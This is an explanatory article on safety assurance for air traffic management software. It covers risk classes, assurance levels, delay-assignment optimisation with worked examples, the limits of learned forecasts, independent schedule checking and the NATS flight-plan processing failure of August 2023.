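# Assurance of machine learning and optimisation in air traffic management

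## How air traffic is managed and how its software is approved

Air traffic management is the set of services that gets aircraft from gate to gate without collisions and without more delay than weather and runway space impose. Air traffic controllers watch aircraft on a screen and give pilots instructions by radio. Before flights depart, airlines and airports agree schedules, and traffic managers hold flights on the ground when too many are heading for the same place. Software supports all of this work, for example by sharing out delay among flights and predicting where aircraft will be. Some organisations are now trying language models for the same work. "Assurance" means the evidence and argument that such a system is safe enough for a stated use. How much assurance a system should have depends on how its errors could affect aircraft in flight.

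### One flight, layer by layer

In 2003, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, described three layers of conflict management that protect a flight. The first, strategic conflict management, includes schedule planning and flow management, which matches the number of flights to the capacity of airports and airspace. The second, separation, is the controller's central safety task and keeps aircraft at least a required distance or height apart. The third, collision avoidance, works on board the aircraft when separation has failed.

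Months before a morning flight from Lisbon to Amsterdam, the airline has a place in the schedule, and Amsterdam airport has set the number of landings an hour it expects to handle in ordinary weather. Nobody can forecast fog that far ahead. Scheduling too many arrivals in one hour doesn't endanger any aircraft, but flow managers then have to deal with the surplus.

Flow managers typically start planning about a week before a flight and keep adjusting the plan until it leaves. In the days before, they compare projected demand with the staff, runways and airspace available. On the day, they react to weather, equipment faults and disrupted schedules. For example, if fog at dawn cuts Amsterdam's landing rate, they might give a flight from Lisbon a later take-off time, so that it waits at the gate with its engines off instead of circling near Amsterdam. These decisions rest on forecasts, and ICAO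 acknowledges that nobody can accurately predict the weather or its precise effect on capacity, or model with certainty how one intervention will affect the overall flow.

If a capacity forecast is too low, flights wait unnecessarily. If it is too high, more aircraft arrive than the controllers can comfortably handle, and they have to slow the surplus down, put it in holding patterns or send it elsewhere. Too high a forecast affects safety because it adds to the controllers' workload, but they usually have tens of minutes to spot the excess traffic and refuse some of it.

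Once the flight is airborne, controllers along the route keep it separated from other traffic, commonly by five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically in radar-controlled cruising airspace. They detect conflicts from current positions and predicted paths, choose a solution, radio it to the pilots and check that the aircraft comply. At this stage they look minutes ahead, perhaps twenty for a controller who plans ahead and only a few for the one talking to the crew. If a controller tells an aircraft to descend through a level that another aircraft occupies, somebody may have a minute or two to notice the error.

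If nobody resolves a conflict between two aircraft, the on-board collision avoidance system is the next defence. It tracks nearby aircraft by their transponder replies and instructs the crew to climb or descend roughly 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. (Researchers have compressed the logic of one such system into neural networks.) If that fails too, the aircraft will avoid a collision only if the pilots see the danger in time or by chance. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) requires the on-board system to be independent of the components that provide separation. It also rules out counting the system's protection when calculating how safe separation needs to be. So the designer of a separation tool cannot argue that a missed conflict is tolerable because the on-board system would probably catch it.

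A landing-time forecast that is wrong by forty minutes therefore carries a very different risk from a descent instruction that is wrong by 1,000 feet. People have time to act before the forecast error could contribute to an accident, whereas after the wrong instruction there may be only one automatic device and half a minute to prevent one. Forecasting errors can affect more flights, though, since a single wrong capacity figure can affect hundreds at once. The same software can also serve more than one layer. For example, a trajectory predictor can feed a delay estimate in one room and a conflict alert in another. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, cautioned in its comments on the ICAO concept that designers need to respect the different nature of the layers.

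### Three kinds of software

Optimisation means computing the decision that minimises a stated quantity, called the objective, while meeting stated constraints. For the Amsterdam fog, the objective might be total minutes of delay and the constraint at most thirty landings an hour. A solution is feasible if it meets every constraint written into the problem, which anyone can check afterwards. Often the solver also proves a lower bound on the objective for all feasible solutions. The difference between that bound and the value of the solution found is the optimality gap. Neither the feasibility check nor the optimality gap shows whether thirty was the right limit.

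A learned model is a function whose parameters are fitted to data instead of set by a programmer. To predict landing times, an engineer might take a year of flights, with their positions, speeds and winds, and fit the parameters until the predictions come close to the recorded times. Engineers usually test the model by measuring its accuracy on flights left out of the fitting. A model can later drift, meaning that it becomes less accurate because the operation has changed, for instance when an airport introduces a new approach route.

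A language model is trained on large amounts of text and generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A traffic manager might use one to summarise the day's restrictions or draft a notice to airlines. A wrong summary can read as smoothly as a correct one, and free text is hard to check against a list of constraints.

### Hazards, severity and tolerable rates

Approval of conventional ground software starts with the harm that could result in the air and works back to the code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) governs this process in the European Union, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes guidance on how to comply. Each assessment covers a change to the "functional system", which includes people, procedures and equipment.

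A provider might want to give its controllers a tool that highlights pairs of aircraft on course to come too close. It would first have to list the hazards. EASA's *Annex IV to ED Decision 2017/001/R* (2017) calls for complete coverage of the credible ones, including those that arise when everything works as designed. The tool could miss a conflict, or freeze with old positions on the screen. It could also work as designed but raise so many needless alerts that controllers stop looking at them.

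Each hazard then gets a severity class. The best-known European scheme comes from *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), issued by EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation for the safety of European air navigation. The class depends on the hazard's worst credible effect.

| Class | Effect | Examples from EUROCONTROL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accident | Mid-air collision; controlled flight into terrain |
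| 2 | Serious incident | Less than half the required separation left, with neither crew nor controller fully in control of the situation |
| 3 | Major incident | Less than half left, but with crew or controller in control; or more than half left without full control |
| 4 | Significant incident | More than half left and the situation fully under control; or a heavier workload for controller or crew |
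| 5 | No immediate effect on safety | No hazardous condition |

With a five-mile minimum, two aircraft passing two miles apart count as a class 2 event if nobody had the situation under control and a class 3 event if the controller did. The missed conflict belongs near the top of the table. An over-optimistic capacity forecast would usually fall in class 4 because it adds to workload, though a provider would have to argue that for its own airspace. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1035/2011* (2011) put the same five classes in EU law, but Regulation 2017/373 repealed it. Providers may now choose their own scheme if it meets the conditions EASA lists. For example, every harmful effect must fall into exactly one category, and severity may not depend on whether a machine or a person caused the accident.

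Severity in turn sets a tolerable rate. EUROCONTROL allowed air traffic management to contribute directly to at most 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, or one in about 65 million hours. "Directly" means that the accident would not have happened without the air traffic event. EUROCONTROL left the other classes blank until it had better incident data, and the figure covers all of air traffic management, so a provider still has to divide it among its hazards. One way of doing so appears in *Multi-ANSP Safety Assessment*, a presentation on a joint scheme for several air navigation service providers. It assumes 100 hazards per air traffic unit, and it lets effects of classes 2, 3 and 4 occur 10³, 10⁴ and 10⁶ times as often as class 1. As a rough illustration, EUROCONTROL's total split equally on those assumptions gives each hazard this allowance per flight hour:

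- accidents: 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 100 = 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰
- serious incidents: 1.55 × 10⁻⁷
- major incidents: 1.55 × 10⁻⁶
- significant incidents: 1.55 × 10⁻⁴

The factors are working assumptions, so the rate of 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour is less precise than it looks, but its order of magnitude matters. It corresponds to an average of one accident in more than six billion flight hours, far more than any test campaign covers.

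For many changes nobody can estimate the accident rate, and EASA then accepts a proxy. Its worked example is a control tower that replaces paper flight strips, on which controllers note the progress of each flight, with digital ones. Whether a lost strip leads to a collision depends on visibility, other traffic and many other factors. But the provider can measure how long controllers look down instead of out of the window, first with paper and then with digital strips, and require that this time does not rise significantly. A proxy must be measurable, have a justifiable causal link to harm, and be separable from the other proxies in use. Flow-management tools seem suited to this approach, and the proxy could be the number of overloaded sectors per month. The weakness of proxies is that a provider cannot calculate overall risk by subtracting an improvement in one from a deterioration in another.

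### Assurance levels and the trace from requirement to test

A tolerable failure rate is hard to apply to software because software does not wear out. Its faults are design mistakes that are present from the first day and cause a failure when a particular input arrives. Regulators therefore convert severity into an assurance level, which sets how rigorously people must develop and check the program. EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2019) bases the level on the worst credible effect of a malfunction, its likelihood, and any other defences in the design or procedures. If two components cannot be shown to be independent, both take the level of the more critical one. Higher levels require more rigorous evidence, and someone other than the developer must do some of the verification.

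EASA names four industrial standards that a provider may use to build such a process. One, written for ground systems, is EUROCAE's *Software Integrity Assurance Considerations for Communication, Navigation, Surveillance and Air Traffic Management* (2012), known as ED-109A in Europe and DO-278A in the United States. It has six levels, from AL1 for software whose failure could be catastrophic to AL6 for software with no safety effect. According to LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools, every level except AL4, which lies between "major" and "minor", matches a level used for airborne software.

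The core of the evidence is traceability. For the conflict tool it might run like this:

1. A safety requirement comes out of the hazard analysis: the tool shall alert the controller to predicted losses of separation in time to act.
2. A software requirement makes it exact: show an alert within two seconds if the predicted distance falls below five miles, and the predicted height difference below 1,000 feet, at any moment in the next eight minutes.
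3. A programmer writes the lines that compare the two predicted values with the two limits.
4. A tester feeds in a pair of aircraft at 4.9 miles and expects an alert, then a pair at 5.1 miles and expects none.

Following the trace forwards reveals requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and following it backwards reveals code that no requirement explains. Unexplained code matters because the provider must show that the software contains no function that harms safety. The more demanding levels add structural coverage, a measurement of how much of the code the requirement-based tests ran. EASA also wants requirements for timing, capacity, accuracy and behaviour under overload. It wants evidence taken from a known version of the program with known configuration data, because test results from one build prove little about a later one.

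The trace amounts to verification, which means showing that a system meets its written requirements. Validation means showing that the requirements are right for the real operation. The conflict tool could pass every test and still be unsafe if eight minutes is too short for the busiest sector. EASA gives "Accuracy must be 5 m" as an example of an incomplete requirement. Without a stated reliability, it means always within 5 m, which no real system achieves.

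EASA acknowledges that in almost all cases nobody can verify a whole system with acceptable confidence at the point where it meets the real operation. Engineers therefore break the system into parts small and simple enough to verify, and argue that if every part meets its requirements, the whole will meet its safety criteria. This argument holds only if the requirements on the parts are complete and correct. EASA adds that a provider may not base its argument on having followed a standard, because applying a method does not guarantee a good result.

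### Certified products and approved changes

Europe uses two different approvals, one of which covers the product. EASA's *ATM/ANS Equipment Attestation* lists three forms of this approval, in place since September 2023: a certificate, a declaration of design compliance and a statement of compliance. Which one applies depends on the equipment's role. Under EASA's *AMC & GM to the Articles of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1768* (2023), equipment needs a certificate if it supports communication between controllers and pilots, or if it enables controllers to separate aircraft or prevent collisions. Flow-management equipment needs only a statement of compliance. Navigation and surveillance equipment needs only a declaration because, according to the regulation's recitals, reproduced by Lexaris, those services have no complete view of the traffic and no active control over separation.

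The other approval concerns the change to the service. According to *Change management in the EU regulatory framework* (Grauers, 2023), the provider, as the one making the change, must assess it and show that it will be safe and compliant. The provider sets out this argument in a safety case and notifies the national authority, which decides whether to review the change. AACR, the Romanian civil aviation authority, for example, does not review changes it considers routine.

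A certificate cannot replace that assessment, because the same certified product may be used in a quiet centre and a crowded one, where procedures and controllers' habits differ. EASA warns that test evidence from one context may not apply in another. Controllers who have practised on a new display may start to expect its alerts while still working with the old one, so the training period may need its own assessment as a stage of the change. The provider must also specify in advance what it will monitor once the system is in service, to show that the assumptions in the safety case still hold. Flow-management tools face the lightest product checks, so their assurance depends almost entirely on how well the provider carries out this assessment and monitoring.

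### What a learned model does to the trace

The conflict tool could use a neural network in place of the programmer's comparison. The network, fitted to recorded encounters, would take the positions and speeds of two aircraft and output the probability of a conflict. The code that runs it is short. It multiplies the inputs by stored parameters, adds the products, applies a simple fixed function and repeats. An engineer can write a requirement for this routine, trace the code to that requirement, test the code and find no fault in it.

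In a neural network, however, no single line of code implements the five-mile requirement. Every line contributes to every answer, and the tool's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of parameters, none of which represents five miles. If the engineer retrains the network on other data, its behaviour changes but its code does not. Structural coverage stops being informative because one test input can run practically all of the code. Tracing code back to requirements also becomes less useful, because a network can respond badly to some rare geometry of crossing paths even when every line of its code is explained.

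EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, accepts that requirements passed down from system to component may not fully describe how a learned system behaves, and that this behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". Under the older software guidance, EASA lets a provider limit the damage through system architecture, service experience and monitoring where the usual process cannot be applied, as with bought-in software. The supplements to ED-109A that EASA lists cover formal methods, object-oriented programming and model-based development, but not machine learning. Regulators in Europe and America are now drafting separate rules for machine learning.

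In the meantime, a tester can still try the network at 4.9 miles, but the result is evidence only about that distance, and someone has to find another argument for 4.8 miles. With the hand-written comparison, a reader could see from the code that both distances would give the same result.

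## Ground delay programmes and the mathematics of assigning delay

Flow managers already assign delay with lists of landing slots, which are much easier to check than the output of a neural network. American managers ration slots according to the airlines' schedules, and in Europe an algorithm called CASA applies a similar rule. Since the 1990s researchers have also worked on optimisation models that search for the list with the lowest delay cost and give a bound on how far the result is from that minimum.

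### How the FAA issues a programme

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control in the United States, and it manages national traffic flow from one command centre. When an airport cannot accept flights on schedule, for instance because of low cloud, the centre can issue a ground delay programme, which holds flights at their departure airports and gives each one a landing slot. The purpose is to limit airborne holding, according to the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*. Button reports in the magazine *Aerospace America* that traffic managers issue programmes for New York at least once a week.

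The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), which later editions have replaced, describes the procedure:

1. The command centre confers with control facilities and airlines to settle how many landings an hour the airport can handle.
2. If it expects significant delays, it decides whether to issue a programme and at what rate.
3. It sends out an advisory that states the airport, the rate, the reason, which departure airports the programme covers or exempts, and any cap on delay.
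4. Software gives each included flight a landing slot and subtracts the estimated flying time. A flight with a slot at 15:40 and two hours ten minutes to fly should take off at 13:30.
5. The departure tower includes that time in the flight's clearance. The destination reports its landings every hour, so that the centre can revise or cancel the programme.

According to NBAA, the American business aviation association, the software works through the flights in order and adds delay until demand matches capacity. Suppose an airport has 45 evenly spaced arrivals between 08:00 and 09:00 but can land only 30 an hour. The programme creates a slot every two minutes and assigns the slots to flights in scheduled order. The first flight lands on time, and the last, due just before 09:00, gets the 09:28 slot.

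Flights receive slots in the order of the airlines' original schedules, a rule known as ration by schedule. *A General Approach to Equity in Traffic Flow Management* (Vossen, Ball and colleagues, 2003) contrasts this rule with the FAA's earlier practice of first come, first served. Under that practice, an airline that reported a late or cancelled flight could lose its place, so airlines were slow to share such news. Now the airline keeps the slot and may use it for another of its own flights. If none of its flights can use the slot, a procedure called compression moves other airlines' flights forward and gives the airline a later slot that it can use. In return, the command centre gets more accurate information about demand.

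### How CASA allocates slots in Europe

EUROCONTROL allocates slots for most of Europe from Brussels with its Computer Assisted Slot Allocation system (CASA). An airline requests a slot by filing a flight plan. The *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025) explains that flow managers first declare a "regulation" for the airport or piece of airspace that is short of capacity, with a start time, an end time and an hourly rate. CASA turns these into a list of empty slots. For example, a four-hour regulation at 28 flights an hour yields 112 slots about two minutes apart.

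CASA then places flights in the list in order of when each is expected to reach the regulated point. Gasparin et al. (2025) call this policy first planned, first served. Each place is provisional until two hours before the flight is due to leave its gate, because new flight plans can displace it. At that point CASA sends the airline and the tower a calculated take-off time. It then checks every minute for a better slot until shortly before take-off. At rates of 20 or more flights an hour, it also keeps back about 5% of the slots for flights whose plans change late.

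A flight from Lisbon to Amsterdam may cross several regulated areas. CASA gives it the longest delay that any of the separate lists would impose and forces it into the other lists with that delay. This rule is quick to apply and easy to explain to an airline, but it sets each flight's delay without comparing all the combinations of delays across the network. According to the manual, the algorithm aims to minimise overall delay, but CASA provides no lower bound to show how much delay a better allocation could avoid.

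If the system fails, nominated airports use an even simpler method, releasing departures at fixed intervals from a plan that EUROCONTROL publishes twice a year. Pierre's manual warns airlines to expect high delays and advises towers to save or print the plan in case the web portal is down too.

### The ground-holding problem as an integer programme

An optimisation model considers all the flights together. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, traces the single-airport version to Terrab and Odoni in 1993 and the version for several airports to Vranas and colleagues in 1994. The single-airport model divides the day into periods, often of 15 minutes. For each flight f and period t it has a variable x(f,t), which equals 1 if the flight lands in that period and 0 if it doesn't. If r(f) is the period in which the flight is due, c(f) the cost of delaying it by one period, and R(t)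 the number of landings the airport can handle, the problem is:

- **Minimise** the sum over all flights and periods of c(f) × (t − r(f)) × x(f,t)
- **One slot per flight:** for each flight, the x(f,t) add up to 1 over all periods from r(f) onwards
- **Capacity:** for each period, the x(f,t) add up to at most R(t) over all flights
- **No fractions:** every x(f,t) is 0 or 1

The last line makes this an integer programme. With several airports, the model needs separate variables for take-off and landing, because a flight can be delayed before either. *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a model. It assigns different costs to ground and airborne delay, with airborne delay typically costing 1.2 to 3 times as much. It also links flights that use the same aircraft, so a late arrival pushes back the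 next departure if the delay exceeds the spare time on the ground.

Bertsimas and Stock Patterson extended the problem in 1998 to the airspace between airports, which controllers divide into sectors with their own capacity limits. In their model, a variable w(f,j,t) equals 1 if flight f has reached sector j *by* period t, and 0 otherwise. If the flight enters the sector in period 4, the variable is 0 for periods 1 to 3 and 1 from then on. To count the flights inside a sector, the model subtracts those that have reached their next sector from those that have reached this one, and the result may not exceed the sector's capacity in that period. Further constraints stop a flight from reaching a sector before it has had time to cross the previous one. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The model keeps each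 flight's route fixed, and Bertsimas and other colleagues added rerouting in 2011.

### Six flights and three periods

A small case can be solved by hand. Flights A, B, C and D are due in period 1, E in period 2 and F in period 3. The airport can land two flights per period, and every period of delay counts equally.

Four flights are due in period 1 and two can land, so at least two must slip past it. By the end of period 2 five flights are due and at most four have landed, so at least one must slip past that too. Each slip across a boundary adds one period of delay. The total is therefore at least 2 + 1 = 3, whatever the schedule. Both of these plans achieve three:

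| | Even plan | Uneven plan |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | A, B | A, B |
| Period 2 | C, D | C, E |
| Period 3 | E, F | D, F |
| Delays | C 1, D 1, E 1 | C 1, D 2 |
| Total delay | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of squared delays | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

Both plans are optimal, since no schedule can beat the lower bound of three. Any plan for this airport has the same total delay as long as it never leaves a slot empty while a flight is waiting. A solver that minimises total delay may return either plan, and the choice can depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the flights in the input file.

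Squaring each delay before summing distinguishes the two plans, because one delay of two periods then counts as much as four delays of one period. The even plan is provably the best under this objective. Delays are whole numbers, so a squared delay is never smaller than the delay itself, and the sum of squares, like the total delay, cannot fall below three. Rationing by schedule would have produced the even plan without any optimisation.

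### Lower bounds, optimality gaps and time limits

With thousands of flights, nobody can find the bound by counting, so the solver computes one. It first drops the rule against fractions, so half a flight can land in one period and half in the next. This "relaxed" problem is much easier to solve. It still permits every real schedule, so its minimum cost can't exceed the cost of any real schedule and is therefore a lower bound.

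If the relaxed solution contains fractions, the solver picks a flight and splits the problem in two, for example into schedules where C lands by period 2 and schedules where it lands later. It solves the relaxed version of each half, splits again where necessary, and discards any branch whose bound is worse than the best real schedule found. The lowest bound among the remaining branches is a lower bound on delay for the whole problem. Suppose the best schedule so far has 1,040 minutes of delay and the bound is 1,000. The optimality gap is then 40 minutes, or just under 4%, and further search could save no more than that. With the "by period t" variables of Bertsimas and Stock Patterson, the relaxed problem often has a solution with few fractions or none, so the solver has little splitting to do.

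A traffic manager cannot wait indefinitely for the gap to close. *Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming* (2026) reports tests of integer programming on increasingly large instances that combine delays with rerouting. The instance labelled 30 took about 216 seconds and ended with no overloaded airspace, while the one labelled 40 took nearly 1,800 seconds and ended with about four overloads. Most runs on instances labelled 50 and above stopped at about 1,800 seconds, evidently a time limit, and the largest instance still had about 67 overloads.

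The solver could return schedules with overloads only because the model penalises overloads instead of forbidding them. A schedule can therefore be "feasible", meaning that it meets every constraint in the model, and still send more flights into a sector than the sector's stated capacity allows. Anyone relying on a solver that can run out of time has to know which limits the model enforces and which it only penalises.

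Rounding causes a smaller problem. Solvers calculate with limited precision and usually accept a constraint broken by around a millionth, or a variable of 0.999999 in place of 1. The error rarely matters when the answer is a list of whole flights, but it can change which of several plans of equal cost the solver returns. Wu and colleagues solved two versions of their model in a setting where the two are mathematically equivalent. The minimum costs matched, but the solver could return different delay assignments, which performed differently when capacity fell short of the forecast. The same run on another computer may therefore produce a different schedule, and a provider that wants reproducible results has to keep the solver version and settings the same and add a rule for breaking ties.

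### When the capacity forecast is wrong

The solver correctly proved that three periods of delay is the minimum if the airport can land two flights per period. Suppose fog lingers and the airport can land only one flight in period 2. C and D are both already in the air, because the even plan scheduled them to land then. C lands and D goes into a holding pattern. In period 3, D, E and F all need to land but there are only two slots, so one of them has to hold until period 4. The even plan has now produced two periods of airborne holding, and the controllers have to manage the extra aircraft.

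A cautious planner could have assumed from the start that only one flight would land in period 2, and scheduled A and B in period 1, C in period 2, D and E in period 3, and F in period 4. This plan produces five periods of delay, all on the ground. If a period of delay in the air costs three times as much as one at the gate, the even plan costs 3 when the forecast is right and 3 + (2 × 3) = 9 when it is wrong. If the probability of lingering fog is p, the even plan's expected cost is 3 + 6p, against 5 for the cautious plan, so the even plan is better only if p is below one third.

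Stochastic models make this comparison for many possible capacities at once and minimise the expected cost. They need a probability for each capacity, which learned models can supply. Wu and colleagues trained small neural networks on 2019 data from 30 large American airports. Each network uses the weather and the runways in use to predict the probability of each possible number of landings or take-offs in every 15-minute period over the next 12 hours. An integer programme then uses those probabilities to assign delays.

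Training such a model is difficult because nobody records an airport's true capacity. An airport that handled ten landings in a quiet quarter-hour might have been able to handle more. The researchers therefore kept only the periods in which an airport seemed to be saturated, for example because average delay had reached 15 minutes. They chose the thresholds largely by judgement, and about a quarter of the data remained.

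The forecasts were not very reliable. For each period the model gave a range that should have contained the actual capacity 90% of the time. For arrivals it did so only at Memphis, and at Charlotte and Phoenix the share was about 46%. The ranges missed the actual capacity too often because they were too narrow, which means the model was overconfident, although Wu and colleagues describe this as underconfidence.

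They tried to compensate with a "distributionally robust" model, which optimises for the worst set of probabilities within a chosen distance of the forecast. The distance measures how much probability has to move and how far. In the six-flight case, if the forecast gives a 25% chance of one landing in period 2 and a 75% chance of two, the even plan has an expected cost of 4.5 and beats the cautious plan. With an allowed distance of 0.1, the worst case moves 10 percentage points of probability from two landings to one. The chance of one landing becomes 35%, the even plan's expected cost rises to 5.1, and the robust model switches to the cautious plan.

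To test this, Wu and colleagues took six days on which their forecasts had been much too optimistic and simulated capacities 10% to 50% below the forecast. With a 10% shortfall, the robust model's costs were within about 1% of the ordinary stochastic model's. At 30% it reduced costs by 7% to 11%, and at 50% by 10% to 16%. Those figures use whichever distance worked best for each day and shortfall, which planners could not know in advance, so they are closer to the maximum benefit than to the expected one. Compared with a conventional model, the robust one reduced costs by 40% to 46% and the stochastic one by about 33% to 45%. But the conventional model assumed that every airport would reach its highest predicted capacity, and few traffic managers would plan on that. The simulation also treated airports as independent, although one storm can reduce capacity at several neighbouring airports.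 There is still a good case for planning with probabilities, but how much it would save in real operations is unknown.

### Which airline waits

Minimising total delay does not determine which flights bear it. Ration by schedule assigns the delay by a rule that airlines accepted in advance, but exemptions distort the allocation. Programmes often exempt flights from distant airports, because those flights must leave hours ahead, when the forecast is least reliable. If D is exempt in the six-flight case, it lands on time and leaves A, B and C with one slot between them in period 1. Total delay is still three periods, but the nearby flights bear all of it. An airline that flies mostly short routes into the airport will lose out day after day. Vossen and colleagues call this exemption bias and propose a way of reducing it.

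Favouring distant flights can reduce total delay. If the fog clears early, a flight waiting an hour away can leave at once and use the new capacity, while one waiting five hours away cannot arrive in time. Hoffman, Ball and Mukherjee (2010) studied a rule that ranks flights by distance and showed that it minimises total expected delay, under certain assumptions about how managers revise the programme. They also found that applying the rule in full shares delay unfairly between airlines, and suggested a version with limits. The schedule with the least delay may therefore not be the fairest, and a solver will account for fairness only if somebody writes it into the objective or the constraints.

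Delays to some flights also matter more to an airline than delays to others. If D and E belong to the same airline and E carries many connecting passengers, the airline may want to swap their slots, so that E lands on time and D two periods late. The swap turns the even plan into the uneven one, which scores worse under the squared objective. American programmes allow such swaps, although the command centre can refuse them, such as when the landing rate is changing rapidly. Zurich Airport went further in live trials in May and June 2025, in which airlines submitted preferences between possible arrival times and software used them to optimise the order of arrivals.

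### Checking a schedule without trusting the solver

A solver is a large and complicated program, often a commercial one whose code the buyer cannot read, so tracing every line to a requirement is seldom practical. Checking its answer is much easier. A separate program needs only the schedule, the flight list and the limits, and can confirm that:

- every flight on the list has exactly one slot, no earlier than the flight can arrive
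- no period has more flights than its capacity
- every aircraft has enough time on the ground between flights
- the total delay, added up again in whole numbers, matches the solver's figure

Such a checker can be short enough to develop and test at a higher assurance level than the solver. If a schedule fails the check, managers can fall back on rationing by schedule. The checker also works on schedules from any other source, including a language model.

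However, the checker must be independent of the solver's equations and input data. The paper by Wu and colleagues defines f as an aircraft's earlier flight and f′ as its next one, but the printed turnaround constraint reverses them, so a late flight delays the one before it. The error may be only in the paper. If it were also in the code, the solver would enforce it and still report a proven optimum, and a checker that copied the formula would miss it. Whoever writes the checker should therefore work from the operational rule, without looking at the solver's equations. The checker should also take its flight list from a separate source, because a count of the solver's output will not reveal a flight missing from its input.

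An independent checker can also verify the lower bound on total delay. In the six-flight case, suppose each flight incurs a penalty of two for using a slot in period 1, one for a slot in period 2 and zero for any later slot. For a flight due in period 1, delay plus penalty is then at least two, whenever it lands. The minimum is one for E and zero for F, so the total for all six flights is at least (4 × 2) + 1 = 9. With two slots in each period, the penalties can add up to at most (2 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 6, so the total delay must be at least three. A solver produces penalties like these when it solves the relaxed problem, and anyone can check them by simple arithmetic. If the solver had to split the problem into branches, the proof needs a set of penalties for every branch and can grow far larger than the schedule.

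Checking that a schedule stays within capacity matters more for safety than proving it optimal. A schedule with four periods of delay where three would do wastes time, whereas one that exceeds capacity adds to controllers' workload. The capacity figure also needs evidence from operations. EUROCONTROL's manual distinguishes "over-delivery", in which more aircraft enter a regulated sector than the declared rate allows, from "overload", in which a controller reports having to handle more traffic than was safe. Over-delivery can result from missed slots or a faulty schedule. If controllers report an overload although traffic stayed within the declared rate, the rate was probably too high for the conditions, and a schedule that passed every check would still have resulted in too many aircraft.

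## The British flight-plan processing failure of August 2023

Before controllers can handle a flight, they need to know that it is coming and by what route. In Britain, the software that supplies this information stopped on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, and took almost six hours to restore. The software was conventional and deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input, and it used neither optimisation nor machine learning. The failure therefore provides a baseline for judging newer systems. NATS, which controls en-route traffic over the United Kingdom, carried out its own investigation. The national regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), commissioned an independent panel, whose findings appear in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

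### One flight plan and two shutdowns

Airlines file their flight plans with EUROCONTROL, which adds waypoints (named positions along the route) and forwards each plan to the countries concerned. In Britain, a message switch passes the plan to a program called FPRSA-R, which extracts the British part of the route and converts it for the older system that feeds controllers' workstations. Frequentis Comsoft supplied both the switch and FPRSA-R.

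The plan that caused the failure was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly that would cross British airspace without landing. It complied fully with ICAO's rules. When it reached FPRSA-R at 08:32, it contained the airline's original route and a longer list that included EUROCONTROL's extra waypoints. The program then went through these steps:

1. It used the longer list to find where the flight would enter British airspace, at APSOV, and where it would leave, at SITET.
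2. It looked for both points in the original route. APSOV was there, but SITET was one of EUROCONTROL's additions. Airlines don't have to name an exit point, so the program had a rule for this case, which was to try the next waypoint beyond the exit.
3. The next waypoint, ETRAT, was also missing from the original route.
4. The one after that was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original route did contain a DVL, but that one was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away.
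5. The flight now appeared to leave British airspace long before entering it. The program could not extract a route between the two points, so it raised a critical exception, an error that it had no other way of handling. It disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode.

The backup system took over, received the same plan and stopped in the same way, less than 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

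More than 3,000 waypoints around the world are thought to share a code with another. According to NATS, a shared code could stop the program only if the two waypoints lay on either side of British airspace, with one of them near the exit. The original route also had to include the earlier waypoint but omit both the later one and the true exit point. The same flight had operated before, but its track varied from day to day and had never met all these conditions.

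### Six hours to restart

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop and staff begin typing in flight data |
| 08:59 | An engineer tries to restart the software |
| 11:00 | Restrictions begin, at 360 flights an hour for all UK airspace |
| 11:47 | The on-call specialist arrives on site |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:39 | NATS engineers hold their first call with the supplier |
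| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restriction ends |

Restarting did not help because the message switch deleted a plan only after FPRSA-R had acknowledged it, and FPRSA-R stopped before acknowledging this one. The plan therefore stayed at the front of the queue, and the switch sent it again whenever the two systems reconnected. Staff had set up a separate queue to hold back new messages, but it did not affect the one already waiting. They believed the switch was sending nothing, so they ruled out a single bad plan and searched for a more complex fault inside FPRSA-R. The supplier's engineers knew how the two products worked together, and on a second call, 19 minutes after the first had begun, they told the switch's operator how to isolate the message.

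Both products were behaving as their designers intended, and the endless loop arose from the connection between them. This is a weak point in the usual argument that a system is safe if each of its parts meets its requirements. NATS runs about 270 systems and considers it "effectively impossible" to keep an up-to-date map of the whole. NATS classed this as a minor finding, but the CAA panel considered it major.

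### Why the software was designed to stop

Controllers use flight data to identify aircraft and plan how to keep them apart, and some of their tools use it to predict conflicts. A wrong route on the screen can look as credible as a correct one. When the flight-plan processing system stopped, it kept any such route from reaching controllers and set off an alarm. NATS (2023) describes this as failing safely, which means that people take over when software cannot proceed in a demonstrably safe way.

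Controllers could keep working because their system already held flight data for the next four hours. That data became less accurate as flights changed their routes, levels and times, so staff entered corrections by hand, giving priority to aircraft already in the air. Flow managers then reduced traffic to a level that manual entry could support. NATS checked the day's radar, flight data and safety reports and found no safety event caused by the failure, and the panel found no report of one either.

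The failure reduced the capacity of British airspace, which handled 5,592 flights that day against a forecast of 7,536. Airlines probably cancelled more than 1,500 flights, and another 575 left nearly two hours late on average. The CAA estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of them through cancellations. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

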